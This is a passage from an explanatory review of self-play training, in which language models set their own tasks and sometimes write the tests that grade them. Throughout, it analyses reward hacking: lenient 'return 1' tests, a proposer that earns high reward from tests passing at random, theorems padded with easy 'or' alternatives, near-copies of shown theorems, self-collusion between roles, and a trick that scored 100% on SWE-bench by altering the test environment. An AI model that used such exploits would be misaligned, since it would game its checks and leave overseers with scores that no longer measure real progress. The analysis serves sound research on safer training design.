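In Absolute Zero, the model mainly just chooses its tasks, which is the mildest degree of self-authorship. Abduction is a partial exception, because the model's own program helps to decide whether an answer is right. But people still set the rewards, and under their rules a lenient program gives the solver full marks and the proposer no reward.

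The system is good evidence that a model can choose its own exercises over hundreds of training steps and improve on tests it didn't write. Because the model couldn't write its own rewards, the system doesn't show that letting it do so would be safe. The proposer's real reward program is the formula that sets its reward to 1 − *s*. If the model could edit that formula, it could replace it with `return 1`. The interpreter would still compute correct outputs, but they would no longer affect the proposer's reward.

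The approach also needs a way to check whether an answer is correct, and researchers have extended it to other fields where such a check exists. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) trains a model to write Rust code using formal verification, in which software proves that a program meets its specification. The paper describes this training signal as sound and impossible to exploit. That claim is reasonable for whether a program meets its specification, but a proof can't establish that the specification was worth meeting.

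*Tempo-Zero* (2026) applies the same idea to questions about videos. It takes the answers from a program's record of what happened and when, not from a judge model or a majority vote. The proposer rewords the question and invents wrong options, but a fixed criterion determines the correct answer. The solver also has to cite the events that support its choice, because it could often guess a multiple-choice answer from isolated frames.

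In most software work, Python can run a test, but someone has to specify what the test should check. If the model writes the tests as well as the tasks, it regains some of the control over its score that Absolute Zero removes.

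## What happens when the model also writes the test?

You can check what a program returns by running it, but there is no equally simple way to check whether an online shop's assistant has handled a customer's request properly. Each request needs its own test. If a model invents the requests, the obvious way to save labour is to have it write the tests too. Systems that write both are the closest researchers have come so far to training the robot that writes its own `tidy_room` program.

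### A task in four parts

Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, gave this job to Llama-3.1-8B in four simulated settings: a set of calculation tools, a collection of web pages, an online shop and an airline's booking desk. As the proposer, the model first explores, for instance by looking up a customer's orders. It then writes a task in four parts. An example in its instructions goes roughly like this:

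| Part | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Instruction | Exchange the steel water bottle in one order for a glass one, and cancel another order |
| Verification function | A program that looks up both orders in the shop's database and returns true if they have changed as requested |
| Example solution | The commands that make these changes |
| Three failure cases | Near misses, such as choosing the wrong new item or the wrong credit card |

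An automatic filter keeps a task only if its verification function accepts the example solution and rejects every failure case. This rules out `return 1`, which would accept the failure cases too.

The same model then attempted the surviving tasks and trained on the attempts that passed. Zhou and colleagues compared it with an earlier method in which the model proposes tasks without exploring first and judges its own attempts without a test program. The table gives success rates on the benchmarks' own tasks, in per cent:

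| Setting | Before training | Model as judge | Self-written tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calculation | 20.3 | 27.6 | 31.8 |
| Web pages | 16.2 | 14.0 | 44.9 |
| Shop | 8.9 | 9.8 | 13.0 |
| Airline | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Average | 12.0 | 12.9 | 23.5 |

Success nearly doubled on average, but the web pages account for more than half of the gain. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tests, because the two methods also differ in whether the proposer explores. In the calculation setting, tasks that the researchers had helped to design and check by hand still worked better than the model's own tasks.

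### A filter that favoured lenient tests

To see what each part of the filter contributed, Zhou and colleagues examined 50 attempts by hand for each version of it:

| The filter requires that the test | Proposals kept | Effect on the marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| runs | 47.7% | many tasks that nobody could complete |
| also accepts the example solution | 9.5% | fewer impossible tasks, but more undeserved passes |
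| also rejects the failure cases | 5.2% | no undeserved passes, but many impossible tasks remain |

The second version let through more undeserved passes because a lenient test accepts almost any example solution, including a wrong one. Suppose 5 of 100 proposed tests accept everything, and the model's example solution is right for 15% of the other 95. Keeping only the tests that accept their example solutions leaves about 14 sound tests and all 5 lenient ones, so the lenient share rises from 5% to about 26%. Some of the tests the second version kept would pass even if the agent did nothing.

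Adding failure cases eliminated undeserved passes in a sample of 50 attempts, though the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Most of the remaining impossible tasks had incomplete instructions, such as a request to return "one of my latest orders" without specifying which.

The filter can only check that the four parts agree with each other, and one model wrote all four. If the tidying robot had to supply one tidy room and three untidy ones, it could write:

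```python
def tidy_room(room):
    return room not in my_three_untidy_rooms
```

This program passes the filter and accepts all the other rooms in the world. Zhou and colleagues never trained their proposer, so although the solver could learn to exploit a lenient test like this one, nothing rewarded the proposer for writing more of them. The doubled success rate therefore shows that a model's tests can be useful for training, but not that they would stay useful if the proposer also trained on the results.

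### How good are models at writing tests?

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write tests for 222 tasks and ran the tests on 4,993 hidden solutions. Each model's tests accepted between 21% and 70% of the correct solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of the incorrect ones. Tests from the highest-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67% and rejected 95%.

Most of the wrongful rejections the researchers analysed came from tests that rejected every solution to their task. For one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted operations and left out a harmless query that the rules allowed. All nine correct solutions used the query, so the test rejected them all. The model had tried its test, but on a solution that didn't use the query, and submitted it without seeing any correct solution pass. In other cases, the model's trial solution passed because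 it relied on the same mistaken assumption as the test. An example solution in Zhou and colleagues' filter can fail to expose errors for the same reason.

An overly strict test is the opposite of wireheading, since it withholds reward that the solver has earned. But these models had nothing to gain from lenient tests, so the results show the mistakes they make without that incentive. The two kinds of error also affect training differently, because a test that rejects everything leaves the solver no successes to learn from, while a lenient one keeps rewarding wrong solutions. GPT-6 Astra's tests accepted about 7% of the solutions that Yin and colleagues had designed to fool them, and a solver that makes thousands of attempts has many chances to find one by accident.

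People write faulty tests too. Zhou and colleagues dropped 40% of the airline benchmark's tasks because the official tests for them counted doing nothing as success. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that developers had screened by hand. A year after the set's release, 26 of the problems still had tests that accepted wrong fixes. The paper also cites a trick that scored 100% without solving anything. It worked because the benchmark ran its tests in an environment that the submitted code could modify, then accepted their output as valid.

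### Planting a bug and choosing the tests that catch it

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues, describes Self-play SWE-RL, a system that does train its proposer. It gives a 32-billion-parameter model a real code repository with the necessary software installed, but no instructions for running the repository's tests. The same model trains both as a bug injector, which breaks the code, and as a solver, which repairs it.

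The injector has to hand in five things:

1. a patch that puts the bug into the code;
2. a script that runs the tests;
3. a list of the test files that will decide whether a repair works;
4. a parser, which is a short program that turns the script's output into "passed" or "failed" for each test;
5. a second patch that removes or weakens some tests, so that they no longer catch the bug.

The solver receives the weakened repository and the second patch in reverse, which shows the tests it has to satisfy. Before that, the system puts the injector's work through a series of consistency checks:

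| Check, in order | What it stops |
| --- | --- |
| The listed test files exist in the original repository and include every file that the second patch touches | test files invented for the occasion |
| The parser reliably turns the output into a result for each test | unreadable results |
| On the original code, at least a minimum number of tests pass | a parser that always reports failure |
| The bug changes at least a minimum number of code files | very small bugs |
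| At least a minimum number of passing tests fail once the bug is in | harmless bugs, and a parser that always reports success |
| Some of the failing tests pass after the second patch | a second patch that hides nothing |
| Restoring any one of the changed files makes at least one failing test pass | files changed only to meet the minimum |

The last check, inverse mutation testing, repairs one damaged file at a time to see whether that file had contributed to the bug. It reverses ordinary mutation testing, which damages code to see whether the tests fail.

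The script and parser work like a reward program, because they decide whether a repair counts as a success. A pair that always reports success, the equivalent of `return 1`, fails the fifth check, and a pair that always reports failure, the equivalent of `return 0`, fails the third. These checks are harder to fool than Zhou and colleagues' filter because they use the original repository, which the model didn't write, as the example of correct code. The injector also has less freedom than an agent that writes a whole reward program, because it chooses which existing tests count and how to read their results but doesn't write the tests themselves.

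To grade a repair, the system starts from the original code, applies both of the injector's patches and then the solver's, restores the listed test files to their original versions, and runs the script. Restoring the files undoes any edit the solver made to them, such as deleting a test or changing an expected answer. The system also erases the repository's history, where the solver could otherwise look up the original code. These steps block the most obvious cheats, but they may not block everything that made the 100% trick possible, because the tests still run alongside code that the solver has changed.

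The solver can also see the tests it has to pass, so it could write code that satisfies them without fixing the bug. Wei and colleagues report no case of this, but suggest keeping some tests hidden in future. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) describes a later self-play system that hides the reference solution and the verifier's internals from the solver.

### The two rewards

The solver makes 8 attempts at each bug. It earns +1 for an attempt that passes all the tests and −1 for any other. If *s* is the solve rate, the injector earns

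- −1 if the consistency checks fail
- −0.8 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1
- 1 − 1.8*s* otherwise

This is a harsher version of Absolute Zero's learnability reward:

| Successes out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injector's reward | −0.8 | 0.775 | 0.55 | 0.325 | 0.1 | −0.35 | −0.8 |

When the solver fails to repair a bug, the system can use the failed repair as a new bug, which combines the original errors with the solver's. Wei and colleagues call these higher-order bugs and include them because they resemble programmers' mistakes more closely than a deleted block of code does.

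Over 150 training steps, the model's success rate rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The model stayed ahead of a copy trained in the same repositories on human-curated problem descriptions and tests. It wasn't just practising the benchmarks' format, because their problems are written in ordinary language, while the problems in self-play were specified only by tests.

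How much the solver learned depended on the instructions for making bugs. When Wei and colleagues asked for bugs without saying how to make them, the injector mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as turning `var = 0` into `var = 1`, and the solver learned least. Telling the injector to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with undoing past changes from the repository's history worked best.

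The solve rate, in contrast, made little difference. Wei and colleagues tried giving the injector +1 for passing the consistency checks and −1 for failing them, regardless of how the solver did, and the results were almost as good. They suspect that a solve rate based on a few attempts is too noisy, and that the injector can learn little from a single number about what makes a bug hard.

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, gained much less from their own implementation of Self-play SWE-RL. Their model went from 27.7% to 29.1% on SWE-bench Pro, and each figure varied by about 1.3 points between evaluations. They used a different model and only 101 starting problems, so this isn't a close replication. A separate test suggests that self-play can produce too few bugs that are useful for training. A solver tried 63 self-made bugs four times each. It failed every time on 47 and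 succeeded every time on 3, which left only 13 with the mixed results this kind of training needs. A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 at least once, so many of the bugs were probably too hard for the solver but not impossible.

### Should one model play both roles?

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that writes both code and tests will collude with itself if it can see the code while writing the tests. It can write trivial tests, and the reward for passing them makes up for the penalty for weak testing.

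Self-play SWE-RL's rewards show how this could happen. Suppose training credited the model with the injector's reward plus the solver's average reward. A bug solved twice in 8 attempts would give the model 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05, and one solved every time would give it −0.8 + 1 = 0.2, so it would get slightly more reward for injecting the trivial bug. Crediting each role with only its own reward, as Absolute Zero does, removes this incentive.

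Wang and colleagues instead train two models, a code writer that is rewarded more when its code passes the tests and a test writer that is rewarded more when the code fails. The system runs every test on a known correct solution and corrects any wrong expected answer, so the test writer can't get credit for failing correct code this way. With the smallest models, this method averaged 57.0% on three coding benchmarks, compared with 55.9% for one model in both roles and 56.2% for training on existing tests. With the largest models, the three methods scored within 0.4 points of each other.

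These results don't establish that single models collude. Wang and colleagues' single-model version hid the code from the test writer to prevent collusion, so they never measured it. They did find that a test writer rewarded only for valid tests ended up writing trivial ones. Wei and colleagues' injector did well on a similar reward, probably because their checks are stricter. A valid bug has to break several tests and involve several files, while a valid test in *Code-A1* only needs to contain a correct answer.

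### Winning without teaching

The proposer's reward has a deeper problem, which Wei and colleagues analyse in an appendix. Let *p* be the true probability that the solver repairs a bug. If the reward were always 1 − 1.8*s*, its average would be 1 − 1.8*p*. The formula also happens to give the right value, −0.8, when every attempt succeeds. But when all 8 attempts fail, it gives 1 and the injector actually gets −0.8. This happens with probability (1 − *p*)⁸ and costs 1.8 each time, so the expected reward is

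1 − 1.8*p* − 1.8(1 − *p*)⁸

| True solve rate *p* | 1% | 10% | 20% | 26% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected reward | −0.68 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The injector's reward peaks at about 26%, though Wei and colleagues, reading from a graph, put the peak at around 20%. Absolute Zero's reward peaks in the same place, because the new formula only stretches the old curve and shifts it down. The harsher penalties therefore don't change which valid bugs give the injector the most reward, but they change how a bad bug compares with an invalid one.

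A test that ignores the solver's work and passes at random 26% of the time earns the injector an average reward of 0.37, the most it can expect from any bug. The solver can't improve its chances by learning. Its successful attempts would be no better than the others, so it would be training on noise. Training would still look healthy, because about 91% of the groups of 8 attempts would contain both successes and failures.

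Requiring tests to be deterministic doesn't solve this, because a test based on a scrambled number can give a fixed result for each piece of code and still pass or fail the solver's 8 attempts effectively at random. Requiring the original code to pass doesn't either, because a test can treat the original as a special case. Self-play SWE-RL restores the test files, which leaves less room for such tricks, but the injector still writes the script and the parser. Wei and colleagues add that even with fixed tests, an injector could put the unpredictable behaviour in the code itself and make the code too tangled for the solver to find it. They doubt that any rule can exclude this in theory while the injector can write arbitrary programs.

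They call this the "dominant" proposer because it gets its best result whatever the solver does. They concede in a footnote that the term isn't strictly accurate for the version with tangled code, since the solver could worsen the proposer's result by failing on purpose. The solver has no reason to do that, so its best response is to do nothing.

A proposer with less freedom can still develop tunnel vision, raising only one difficulty setting. For example, it could chain many small problems of the same kind and require the solver to get them all right. A solver that gets each problem right 90% of the time would solve a chain of 13 about 25% of the time. Once the solver improves to 95% per problem, the proposer can double the chain to 26 and bring the solve rate back to about 26%.

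### Limited self-play

Besides grounding the tasks in real data, Wei and colleagues recommend limiting self-play so that the proposer stays close to the strategy in its original instructions, while still learning to pass the consistency checks and roughly judge difficulty. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's ordinary language unless the training stays grounded in human language. When they tried having the model write problem descriptions in English, it copied the tests, wrote incoherently and repeated the same patterns.

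Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, provide some evidence on grounding. One model planted bugs in short Python programs and fixed them, and the generator earned most for bugs of medium difficulty. It couldn't touch the tests, which came with the programs. Even so, its bugs drifted towards ones that were hard but unrealistic, and the fixer's performance on bugs made by people rose at first and then fell. The researchers then rewarded the generator for resembling a set of 900 reference bugs and mixed some of those bugs into the fixer's training:

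| Bugs repaired | Ordinary self-play | With reference bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Made by people | 63.7% | 65.0% |
| Written by a model, edited by people | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Made by a weaker model | 8.7% | 21.3% |
| Made by a stronger model | 12.6% | 21.3% |
| Average | 29.1% | 36.1% |

Grounding helped in every category, but least on the bugs that people had made. Alone, the mixing raised the average by only 0.4 points and the reward by only 1.8. The experiment also shows that a proposer can drift away from useful tasks without writing any tests or following a deliberate strategy.

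Wei and colleagues present the dominant and tunnel-vision proposers as theory and don't report seeing either in training. They suggest that a proposer unaware of its own situation might never devise such strategies, even if it were superintelligent. This is plausible for the elaborate versions, which require the proposer to know that its reward depends on the solver's success rate.

Simpler forms of wireheading are harder to rule out. Real test suites often contain flaky tests, which sometimes fail even when the code is correct, and the injector is instructed to leave them out. If it includes one by accident, even a perfect repair will sometimes fail, which can move the solve rate of an easy bug into the range that earns a high reward. Training would then favour similar bugs, even if the injector never planned to exploit the reward. Eurisko's H59 likewise added its name to the list of discoverers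 without planning to.

The absence of such behaviour in the experiment is also weak evidence, because the solve rate had little influence on the injector. If the injector barely learned to make bugs of the right difficulty, it probably had little chance to learn to fake the difficulty. A more capable model, a longer run or a less noisy estimate of the solve rate would make the reward more effective, but would also strengthen the incentive to exploit it. Wei and colleagues couldn't test longer runs, because training became unstable and the model started to produce gibberish.

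Limiting self-play is a sensible precaution for now, but someone has to decide when to stop. That decision needs an outside measure, such as performance on real problems, because the solve rate looks the same whether the solver is learning or guessing. The precaution also restricts what self-play can achieve. Wei and colleagues hope to train agents that surpass human programmers, as AlphaZero surpassed human chess players, but AlphaZero did so through the exhaustive self-play that they advise against.

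## Do task-setting models learn to game the reward for good tasks?

Self-play SWE-RL could hardly show whether a proposer learns to exploit its reward, because the runs were short and the solve rate barely influenced the bug injector. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, with a longer run and a verifier that neither role can fool. They trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a formal language in which software checks every step of a proof. The proposer can't get a false proof accepted, but it can still earn reward for theorems that teach the solver nothing.

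### Three copies of one model

The aim was to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, from school to undergraduate mathematics. In each round, the solver tries every target 8 times. For each target the solver has never proved, the proposer writes an easier theorem that might help prove it. The solver tries these theorems too, and trains on its successful proofs. A third role, the Guide, reads both theorems and rates how useful the new one looks. All three roles start as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, but only the solver and proposer train.

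The proposer's reward is a product:

R = R_solve × R_guide

The first factor is a learnability reward. If *s* is the solve rate, R_solve is 0 when *s* = 0 or when the theorem is among the easiest 30% in the batch, and 1 − *s* otherwise. The second factor combines three ratings by the Guide: relevance to the target (0 to 5), complexity of the conclusion (0 to 4), and whether any premises are redundant (0 or 1). If the complexity is 3 or 4, R_guide is 0. Otherwise

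R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

so the best possible score is 8. Here is how four invented theorems would do, assuming that none is among the easiest 30%:

| Theorem | Solved | R_solve | Relevance, complexity, redundancy | R_guide | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A useful step towards the target | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 4, 0, 0 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Tidy but unrelated | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
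| Related but very convoluted | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 4, 4, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A copy of the target | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0 |

The factors are multiplied, so a theorem that scores 0 on either one gets no reward. Copying the target usually fails because the solver can't prove it yet. The formula penalizes complexity more than irrelevance, since a tidy but unrelated theorem still gets two-thirds of the useful one's reward.

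### Strings of alternatives

Bailey and colleagues also ran the system with R_solve as the only reward. After about 4 million generations (outputs sampled from the models), the proposer began to write many more theorems that the solver could sometimes prove. Over 80% of its theorems had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length.

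A probable reason is that "or" makes difficulty easy to adjust. Take the claim that, for any real number x,

x > 3, or x² < x, or x + 1 > x

The third alternative is always true, so proving it is enough to prove the whole claim. A solver that starts with the first or second makes no progress. Adding alternatives can therefore make an unprovable claim provable while still hiding the easy alternative, which keeps the solve rate above 0 and below 1. The solver practices finding the easy alternative, which helps little with the target. This strategy looks much like the tunnel-vision proposer's, with the number of alternatives as its only difficulty setting.

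With the Guide, conclusions stayed about as long as those of the targets, and "or" stayed about as rare in them. For one target about the sides of a triangle, the guided proposer wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, a natural first case in a proof, while the unguided proposer wrote a convoluted set of alternatives.

### How much did the gaming cost?

The unguided system gave the solver more to train on, but the solver proved fewer targets at every stage of training. To estimate where each method would end up, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved at least once:

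share solved after C generations = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting share, C_mid sets when the curve rises, B sets how fast it rises, and A is the ceiling it approaches. The fitted ceiling was 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it.

That gap of 1.6 points is about 53 theorems. The researchers refitted the curve for their main run 100 times, each time to a random half of the data, and the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%. They advise caution about smaller differences. The gap is larger than that, but if both ceilings are uncertain by 1.1 points and the errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is √(1.1² + 1.1²), or about 1.6 points, as large as the gap itself. Refitting also doesn't measure how much a second training run would differ from the first.

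There is strong evidence that the proposer's theorems degenerated, since a rise from under 10% to over 80% is far too large to be noise. The evidence that this lowered the ceiling is much weaker. The lead throughout training supports it, but the points on one training curve depend heavily on each other. The damage might grow in longer runs, because the theorems only degenerated about halfway through this one.

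### Freezing the proposer or hiding the targets

Two other variants help to put the Guide's contribution in proportion:

| Version | Proposer trains | Proposer sees the target | Guide | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | yes | yes | yes | ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | yes | yes | no | ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | no | yes | no | worse than both, better than no proposer |
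| Hidden targets | yes | no | no | no better than no proposer |

A frozen proposer can't learn to game its reward, because nothing reinforces the tricks. But the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen proposer could write, and fewer of its theorems were useful. A proposer that kept learning was still more useful, even though it gamed its reward.

The proposer that didn't see the targets wrote many theorems of the right difficulty, but they didn't help solve the targets. The no-Guide version differed only in that it saw the targets, so showing the proposer the targets seems to have mattered more than adding the Guide. This is encouraging for designers who have a list of problems they want solved, but an agent that sets its own goals has no such list.

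The solver can also undermine the proposer's reward. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a method that compares each attempt with others at the same problem, its proofs lost their variety. If a solver writes nearly the same proof every time, its 8 attempts succeed or fail together. A theorem it might have proved in 2 of 8 attempts is instead proved in none or all of them, and the proposer usually gets no reward in either case. With so little reward to learn from, the proposer didn't improve, and the system reached about the same ceiling as CISPO without a proposer. In the main runs, the solver trained only on successful proofs of problems it had solved in at most half of its attempts, and its proofs stayed varied.

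The full system's ceiling was 7% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. After 6.3 million generations, it had also solved more targets than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family does in four attempts at each. This comparison favors the system's smaller model, because its total includes every success over many rounds of 8 attempts.

### Falling label accuracy in R-Zero

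Other self-play systems also get worse after a promising start, though most have a weaker verifier, which makes the cause harder to identify. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained a proposer to write mathematics questions without supplying any answers. The solver answers each question 10 times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If that answer has a share *p* of the attempts, the proposer earns

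1 − 2 · |*p* − ½|

less a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest when exactly half of the attempts agree.

Huang and colleagues checked the labels with two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini. They also tried a version in which a single model played both roles. For a model with 4 billion parameters, they found:

| Training step | 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |
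| Correct labels, according to Gemini | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |
| Mathematics score | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Correct labels with one shared model | 63% | 47% | 33% | 34% |
| Mathematics score with one shared model | 47.3 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 |

An ambiguous question could earn the full reward here. If half of the attempts follow one reading and half follow another, *p* is one half, even though the question may have no right answer. The filter on training questions wouldn't remove it, because it keeps questions on which 3 to 7 of the 10 attempts agree. But the falling accuracy doesn't prove that the proposer learned to exploit ambiguity. The questions also became harder, as intended, and votes are wrong more often on hard questions, even well-posed ones. The solver from step 15 got 59% of the first set right and 47% of the third, judged against GPT-4o's answers.

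Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline either. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse when 71% of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when 49% were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that the questions may also have lost variety.

### A penalty that fell while repetition rose

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that R-Zero's questions became less varied during training. R-Zero's repetition penalty groups the questions in a batch by how much their wording overlaps, and penalises each question according to the size of its group. The penalty fell during training, which suggested that variety was growing. But the share of new questions that GPT-4o considered equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%.

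The penalty compared wording, so a model could reword a puzzle about chickens and rabbits as one about cars and wheels, which is easier than writing a new puzzle. It also covered only the current batch, so old questions could come back in a later round.

Li and colleagues closed both gaps. Their system translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it, compares the programs, and keeps a memory of earlier rounds. The table shows average mathematics scores for a model that started at 42.6:

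| System | Score |
| --- | --- |
| R-Zero at its best, after three rounds | 49.1 |
| R-Zero after five rounds | 42.9 |
| R-Diverse after five rounds | 52.6 |
| R-Diverse without the memory | 49.6 |
| R-Diverse without the comparison of programs | 50.5 |

R-Zero lost nearly all its gains. R-Diverse kept improving for all five rounds even though it still takes its labels from majority votes, which suggests that repetition harmed R-Zero more than wrong labels did. But GPT-4o judged 53% of R-Diverse's questions at the end to be repeats, so the new penalty reduced repetition without eliminating it.

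### Making the solver fail

*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave the proposer a simpler and riskier aim. A reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, scores the solver's answers to everyday requests. The proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score, so it rises when the solver does badly. This reward does not distinguish hard requests from impossible ones, whereas Absolute Zero and Bailey and colleagues' system both give no reward for a task that the solver never completes.

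Some runs ended in what the researchers call "adversarial nonsense". In one common pattern the solver answered most requests in Python, whether or not that helped, because one reward model gave such answers high scores. The solver was gaming the verifier, so this pattern is little evidence of what proposers do when the verifier is sound.

The remedy, which resembles the Guide, is to have a frozen copy of the starting model rate each exchange from 0 to 7. It gives points for a clear request and a helpful answer, and both roles receive the rating as extra reward. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The table shows how often each model's answers beat those of the original model. Two equal models would each win about a third of the time, because ties count separately.

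| | From the original model | After ordinary training on an existing set of requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before self-play | – | 40.9% |
| Self-play without the quality rating | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality rating | 40.6% | 43.1% |

After ordinary training, the quality rating made little difference, whether it came from the original model or a larger one. It is also a weaker barrier than Bailey and colleagues' Guide. The rating is added to the rest of the reward, so a proposer can make up for a low rating by making the solver fail badly enough. When the Guide gives 0, the whole reward is 0.

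### Can a measure of learning expose the problem?

If rewards can rise while the tasks get worse, designers need another gauge. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, propose measuring how much a model can learn from the tasks. They train a model on a batch of tasks and add up, over every token in it,

(surprise when the model first meets the token) − (surprise after training)

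Trivial tasks score low because they were never surprising, and random ones score low because they stay surprising.

Liu and colleagues applied this to nine rounds of Absolute Zero with a 3-billion-parameter model. The solver's rewards rose on all three types of task, while the learnable information fluctuated without a trend. They conclude that rising rewards can hide a collapse.

Their data support this only weakly. For induction tasks, the measure was close to either 76 or 460 thousand bits in every round, and the other two types also switched between a low level and a high one. Real changes in the tasks probably wouldn't fall so neatly into two levels. The method picks one stage of training to measure, and a switch between two stages might produce the same pattern. The proposer also doesn't seem to have been gaming its reward in every case. On abduction tasks its average reward fell from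 −0.15 to −0.46, and in Absolute Zero only invalid proposals score below 0, so many of its proposals were probably invalid. The researchers warn that the measure is new and that learnable information isn't necessarily useful.

### Rewarding the direction of learning

*CompassPlay* builds a similar idea into its reward for tasks that push the solver in the same direction as some reference problems. Let *g* be the gradient of the solver's error on a new task with a verified solution, and g_ref the gradient of its error on the reference problems. A small training step of size η (eta) on the new task would reduce the error on the reference problems by about

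η · (g · g_ref)

This product is larger when the gradients point the same way, but also when *g* is long. If g_ref is (1, 0), a task with gradient (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 and one with gradient (3, 4) scores 3, although the two tasks' gradients point in the same direction. A proposer could therefore raise its reward with tasks that produce large gradients. *CompassPlay* uses the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is 0.6 for both tasks. Runs with the cosine ended about 2 to 3 points higher than runs with the plain product, though the researchers ran each version only once.

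In the coding experiment, where the proposer never saw the reference problems, the new reward also beat Absolute Zero's by 1.5 points on coding. The gain in mathematics was about as large as the variation between runs. Computing the gradients makes each step take 37% longer. After 60 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), the two methods scored about the same, at 57.2% and 57.4% on coding and 47.1% and 46.9% on mathematics. The new reward's advantage appeared only later, so it seems to improve final performance more than the speed of learning.

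The Lean experiment went wrong because the proposer learned to return the theorem it was shown. The experiment used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 targets, but it showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved and used the gradient of that proof as the reference. By round 75, 96% of the proposer's eligible theorems were near-copies, and an earlier check found that 77.5% were the original with only the names changed. With a plain difficulty reward, near-copies fell below 1%. Copies could still qualify for reward because the solver sometimes fails to prove a theorem it has proved before.

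The researchers then multiplied the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 − J, where J is the overlap between the words and symbols of the two statements, so an exact copy earns no reward.

| Proposer's reward | Near-copies at round 115 | Average lead over the difficulty reward, in targets solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine only | 71% | +3.1 |
| Novelty only | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | +13.6 |

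After 150 rounds, the solver had solved 2,031 targets with the combined reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. The combined reward reached 2,010 with 40% fewer GPU-hours. With only one run per method, the 21-target lead and the differences in the table could easily be chance, though the copying is unlikely to be. The proposer that mostly copied did no worse than the one rewarded for difficulty, so a proposer can game its reward blatantly without measurable harm to the solver.

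### Real solve rates, useless tasks

In Africa and Ting's terms, these proposers hacked their rewards but didn't wirehead. The unguided Lean proposer had no influence over how the system counted successes. Its solve rates were accurate, because the solver failed some attempts and Lean accepted the other proofs. But the reward wrongly treated a middling solve rate as a sign of a useful theorem. A better-specified reward can fix this kind of fault, and the Guide is an attempt at one.

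The failure still resembles wireheading in the way that matters most to someone monitoring the system, because reward stays high but no longer measures what it was meant to. The copying proposer comes closest to wireheading. It had access to what the system would compare its work with and learned to return the same thing, which scores well regardless of the theorem's value.

A robot that installs `return 1` as its reward function learns nothing more, but the unguided proposer still had to write theorems that an improving solver could prove only sometimes. Its solver did better than one with a frozen proposer, so some of that practice was evidently useful. A sound verifier limits the harm because the solver is never rewarded for a wrong proof, even when the theorem is pointless.

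### Is the Guide an independent check?

The Guide began as a copy of the model it supervises, so it may share the proposer's flaws in judgment. If the proposer writes a useless theorem that it would rate as elegant, the Guide may rate it as elegant too. The Guide is frozen, so training can't reward it for leniency. But the proposer could still learn to write theorems that the Guide overrates, much as Simonds and colleagues' learner fooled a frozen judge whose instructions were vague.

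Bailey and colleagues gave the Guide specific instructions and refined them. After a long test run, they read the resulting theorems, noted their flaws, and told the Guide to mark down theorems with those flaws. The final instructions give the highest complexity rating to a conclusion with three or more largely unrelated alternatives, and that rating makes the reward 0. They also trained the Guide on 2,048 sample ratings written by GPT-4.1 mini, mainly because the Guide had produced ratings in the right format only 55% of the time.

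People had already identified this kind of trick, and the model enforced a rule against it. That is useful, since people could hardly read every theorem in a long run, but it is weaker evidence for the researchers' central hypothesis, that a language model can tell whether a smaller problem will help with a larger one. Writing the Guide's instructions before anyone had seen the degenerate theorems would have tested that hypothesis better. The stable results do suggest that, at least in this run, the proposer found no equally damaging trick that the rules had missed.

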